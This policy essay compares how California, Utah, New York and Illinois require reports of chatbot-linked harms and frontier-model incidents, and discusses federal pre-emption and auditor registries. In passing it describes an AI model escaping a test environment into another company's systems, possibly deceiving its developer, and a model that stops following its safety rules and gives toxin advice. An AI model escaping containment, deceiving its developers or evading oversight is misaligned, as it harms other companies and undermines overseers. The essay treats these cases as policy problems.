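Two kinds of harm don't need to be reported to the same office just because they come from the same source. A factory reports its pollution to one agency and its workers' injuries to another, and this usually works well. Combining the reports helps when one failure causes both harms. Rushed safety testing could plausibly cause both, but a badly isolated test environment has little to do with how a chatbot talks to a grieving teenager.

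One office could also notice patterns that two offices would miss. Suppose an update makes a model stop following its safety rules late in long conversations. Three families complain that it stopped offering their children a crisis hotline, and a researcher finds that it gives advice on making a toxin. Each report looks like an isolated fault, but an office that received all four would have reason to suspect the update.

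An official could see this pattern only if the reports named the model and version. SB 53's list of required items includes neither, and SB 243's total covers a whole year of an operator's referrals. If California merged the two duties without changing what companies must report, the new office could not connect the short statement required by SB 53 with the yearly total required by SB 243.

A single system might also cover an adult's death after long chatbot conversations, which neither law's reporting rules now cover. A joint law with two narrow categories would still miss such a death. A general category for "other serious harm" would include it, but could also bring in the many minor reports that the California Report aimed to avoid. California could first try the general category in voluntary reports from the public, then require companies to report only the kinds of harm that proved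 important.

A joint office might also find it easier to hire technical staff. Few people can judge a technical evaluation of an AI model, and AI companies pay them well. If OES and OSP each needed half of such a person's time, both might struggle to justify the hire, while a joint office could offer one full-time job. When TechNet opposed the commission on audit standards, it warned of "two parallel and potentially inconsistent compliance regimes" for the same technology. It was objecting to the burden of audits on companies, but a company that has to explain the same model to two offices could make the same complaint.

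A joint office would also have no second office to catch its mistakes, but California's two offices don't provide that check now because they see different cases. When an OES official said in August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, no other state office had a duty to form its own view.

### One intake point with separate rules

California could keep specialist offices and collect every report in one place. Companies would file through a single portal, and the law would set a severity level, deadline, recipient and publicity rule for each kind of report. The California Report's proposal for a central office is the closest one published in the state. The more detailed rules in this table are a sketch, and no one is known to advocate them.

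| | Death linked to a chatbot | Escape from a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Who files** | The operator, when it learns of a possible link | The developer, when it discovers the escape |
| **Severity level** | Serious harm to one person | Near miss that could have caused mass harm |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if the model is still active outside the test |
| **Lead office** | Department of Public Health | OES |
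| **Copies** | Attorney general; the model's developer, if it is another company | Companies whose systems the model entered; federal investigators |
| **Publicity** | Yearly count for each operator, with no details about the person | Secret until companies fix the weakness, then a public summary |

Every report would begin with the same questions: which model and version was involved, what happened, who was harmed and whether the danger continues. Suppose a woman tells the company behind a small companion app that her adult son died after months of conversations with one of its characters. The company has 15 days to report a possible link, and filing is not an admission that the chatbot contributed. The intake officer searches for the model version and finds that another company, which rents the same model for a different app, reported a similar death in the spring. Neither company could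 have known about the other's report. The Department of Public Health would take the lead, and the model's developer would receive a copy because only the developer could change the model.

If the Hugging Face attack were repeated, the developer would report that its model had left the test and entered another company's systems, without first deciding whether the model had deceived anyone. OES would lead, and the attacked company would receive the technical details it needed to protect itself. The public would get a summary later. If the same model version had also appeared in reports about chatbot users, the intake officer would tell both lead offices. SB 243's yearly count could continue through the same portal, since it measures how a safeguard operates and does not describe incidents.

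This design has drawbacks. Very small operators would have to report deaths as well as count referrals, and some reports would contain sensitive information about people who had died. When several agencies receive the same report, each may assume that another is handling it, so every report needs a lead office. Officials would also send some reports to the wrong agency. For example, an attack planned with a chatbot's help could belong with the police, OES or the Department of Public Health.

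California could start on a small part of this design without a new law. SB 53 already lets OES pass incident reports to appropriate state agencies, which could include the Department of Public Health, and OES staff can read the public referral totals on OSP's website. But no company has to file a report of a chatbot-linked death, so neither office would have those reports to share.

### Utah's combined bill

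Fiefia's frontier bill, HB 286, came closest of any state bill to a single system. His announcement in Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, said that he wrote it with "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" and that 90% of Utah voters supported it. The text of 28 January 2026, in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), borrowed much from SB 53, including its computing threshold and its figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, and those that ran chatbots likely to attract minors to publish a child protection plan as well.

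The bill kept the two plans separate but joined the reports. A large frontier developer would have had 15 days to report either of two kinds of "safety incident" to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy:

- **A child safety incident.** A chatbot with at least a million monthly users treats a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.
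- **A critical safety incident.** The list resembled SB 53's but was broader in places. Theft of model weights counted even if nobody was hurt, and so did a loss of control that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

The bill required a warning to the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours only if a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It combined one office with two levels of urgency, much as the single-intake design would.

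HB 286 would have covered some harms that California's reports miss. If a chatbot recklessly encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide, its developer would have had to report the death. A child's severe distress could also have required a report, even without any mention of self-harm. But developers might have reported few such cases, because a company facing a lawsuit over a death would be very reluctant to tell the state that its chatbot had behaved recklessly. A duty to report any possible link between a chatbot and a harm would avoid that problem.

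The bill would have missed other cases. An adult's death would not have counted as a child safety incident. The bill also used one definition of who must report for both harms, which covered only large frontier developers. The operator of a companion app built on another company's model would therefore have had no duty to report, however many children used the app. To cover both small chatbot operators and frontier developers, a joint law would have to define them separately.

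HB 286 would have handled test escapes only slightly better than SB 53. Under HB 286, the Hugging Face attack might have qualified as a loss of control even though nobody was injured, and OpenAI would not have had to decide whether its models had deceived it. But OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is also the main dispute under SB 53.

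The bill is also an example of how a shared office can extend secrecy, because it would have let Utah classify both kinds of incident report as protected records. Starting in November 2027, the office would have given a legislative committee anonymized totals each year, along with recommendations for changing the law. Parents could not have used those totals to compare companies, whereas Californians will be able to make rough comparisons using SB 243's referral counts.

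Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). On 12 February, a White House office sent Utah lawmakers a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no further reasons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the pressure three days later. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside and that it never received a final vote.

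Fiefia's separate chatbot bill, HB 438, also failed. The House passed it 68 to 1, but it lost a Senate vote on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills. The two bills had the same sponsor in the same session, so comparing them is a rough test of the coalition argument. The chatbot bill got further, which slightly favors separate bills. But no public account describes a split between HB 286's child-safety supporters and its frontier supporters. Parents RISE!, an advocacy group, defended HB 286 as the "bare minimum" and criticized federal officials for trying to kill it. Federal pressure explains HB 286's failure better than its combined design does.

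### New York and Illinois

New York, like California, addresses the harms in two separate laws. Its companion law requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, while its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and that the state's financial regulator would house a new oversight office. Only the RAISE Act requires reports to the state. The companion law has no equivalent of SB 243's yearly count, so chatbot operators do not have to tell the state how often they use their protocols.

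Illinois also has a separate law for frontier models, SB 315, which covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It largely mirrors SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor must be able to see all the material it reasonably needs, and must describe any significant departure from the law. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the audit reports, and developers must publish summaries. Both states gave their emergency agencies a role, but unlike California's OES, the Illinois agency can compare what a developer says with what an auditor found.

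The three states did not choose separate frontier laws independently, so their agreement is weaker support for separation than it appears. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and legislators who adapt a law usually keep its scope unless somebody gives them a reason to change it. The pattern shows that SB 53's design is easy for other states to adopt, but not that they tried a joint system and found it worse.

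### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws, and recent federal proposals to do so threaten SB 53 more than SB 243. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for a legislative proposal to pre-empt state AI laws. Section 8(b) requires the proposal to leave alone "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but does not mention laws on catastrophic risk.

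Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law center at Stanford, points out that the order's protection for child safety, in section 8(b), nominally limits only the proposal to Congress. Other sections create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and call for a list of laws to target. The federal government could therefore leave a child-safety law out of the proposal and still sue to block it.

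SB 243 might not fully qualify for the exception either. Its yearly count covers crisis referrals to users of all ages, so a federal drafter could treat it as a general rule for chatbots and pre-empt it. Adam's Law, which protects users under 18, fits the exception much better. The new child-safety duties are therefore the most likely to survive, but they include no regular report of harm to the state. SB 243's count, the only yearly public count of chatbot referrals, is less likely to survive.

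Politics probably explains the exception better than any theory about which harms states should regulate. Tech Policy Press describes the order's promise to protect children and other groups as a concession to critics who had helped defeat pre-emption in Congress. The order made no comparable promise about frontier safety. Child protection then came first in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its March recommendations to Congress.

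In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 would be an obvious target because it regulates developers. SB 243 regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, so the bill probably wouldn't pre-empt its referral count requirement. A state rule about how to train a chatbot to answer suicidal users would be harder to classify.

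The draft would still have regulated frontier developers, and would have required large ones to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year, which SB 53 does not require. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). No federal law is known to have overridden SB 53 or SB 243 by early December.

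The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the December order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can direct federal lawyers to sue, and the Utah memo shows that the White House can also discourage a state from passing a law.

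Putting both duties in one statute would probably not have protected the frontier duty. Congress can override one section of a state law, or a court can strike one down, while the rest stays in force. HB 286 included a clause to preserve its remaining sections if a court struck one down. The bill's child protection plan did not prevent White House opposition either, although Mintz notes that the administration's own order had hinted that child-safety laws might be exempt. The White House memo gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the bill prompted the opposition.

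Separate laws therefore give SB 243 some protection, while SB 53 is about as exposed as it would be in a joint law. Utah's experience suggests that a joint law could have been worse for the chatbot duty, since the child protection plan there stalled along with the rest of the bill. California could keep this advantage and still send both reports to one office, because under separate laws one duty would survive if Congress overrode the other.

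The America First Policy Institute, a conservative group that supports Trump's AI agenda, wants federal law to treat both child safety and transparency as protections, and to distinguish them from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates". SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so if Congress adopted that distinction, federal law might preserve or override SB 53 and SB 243 together.

### Shared auditors and separate reports

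Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 connect the two fields in one respect, because the same auditors may work in both. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's early analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), justified a registry of AI auditors by citing weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and models that evade oversight, and did not propose a separate profession for each risk.

Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits. They must be independent of the companies they audit, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the companion law, which lets the agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A company may pay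 such an organization to assess it, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Neither law creates a duty to be audited. SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire a verifier to develop or operate AI in California, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Any duty has to come from other laws, and so far one exists only for chatbots. Adam's Law requires audits of chatbots that children can use, whereas SB 53 requires no audits. The shared profession will therefore have guaranteed work on chatbots and mostly voluntary work on frontier models.

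The largest chatbot operators must finish their first audits under Adam's Law by 1 January 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. Unless the agency opens the registry early, unregistered auditors could carry out much of the first round.

A shared pool still makes sense because auditors are so scarce. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other industry groups called the existing system for AI audits "virtually non-existent". If they were right, California would struggle to build two separate professions. The Senate committee also quoted a 2024 federal report, which expected some audit guidance to apply to all AI systems and some to be specific to each field. An auditor could use the same methods in both fields to check whether a company keeps reliable logs, then call in a clinician to judge a crisis detector or a security expert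 to judge a sandbox.

The auditors' findings will not go into the two reports, though. Verifiers under SB 813 must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their own methods, funding and independence, but not on the dangers they found at particular companies. If a firm audited OpenAI's chatbot for Adam's Law and later noticed the same weakness in one of the company's frontier models, SB 813 would not require it to tell OES or OSP.

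The attorney general is the official most likely to see evidence from both fields. That office already enforces SB 53 and receives safety employees' reports, and it will also receive summaries of the chatbot audits. It could compare the two sets of records on a single company without a new law, although no law requires it to.

*OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 813, AB 1405, Adam's Law and a bill on AI and biological threats together on 9 September. The article's details need caution because it comes from a site that appears to publish machine-written news, and it wrongly describes SB 813 as making risk assessments mandatory. If its date is right, OpenAI endorsed the bills on the day Newsom signed the two auditing bills and the day before he signed Adam's Law. By then the Legislature had settled the text of all three, so the endorsement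 could not have changed what they required.

The endorsement shows that a large company can support rules on both children's chatbots and catastrophic risk. It doesn't show that OpenAI wants to combine the reports, because none of the three laws would combine them. Nair also reports that OpenAI wanted federal safety rules to apply only to the leading laboratories and to exempt startups. Adam's Law, a child-safety law that OpenAI endorsed, has no size threshold, so it covers startups too.
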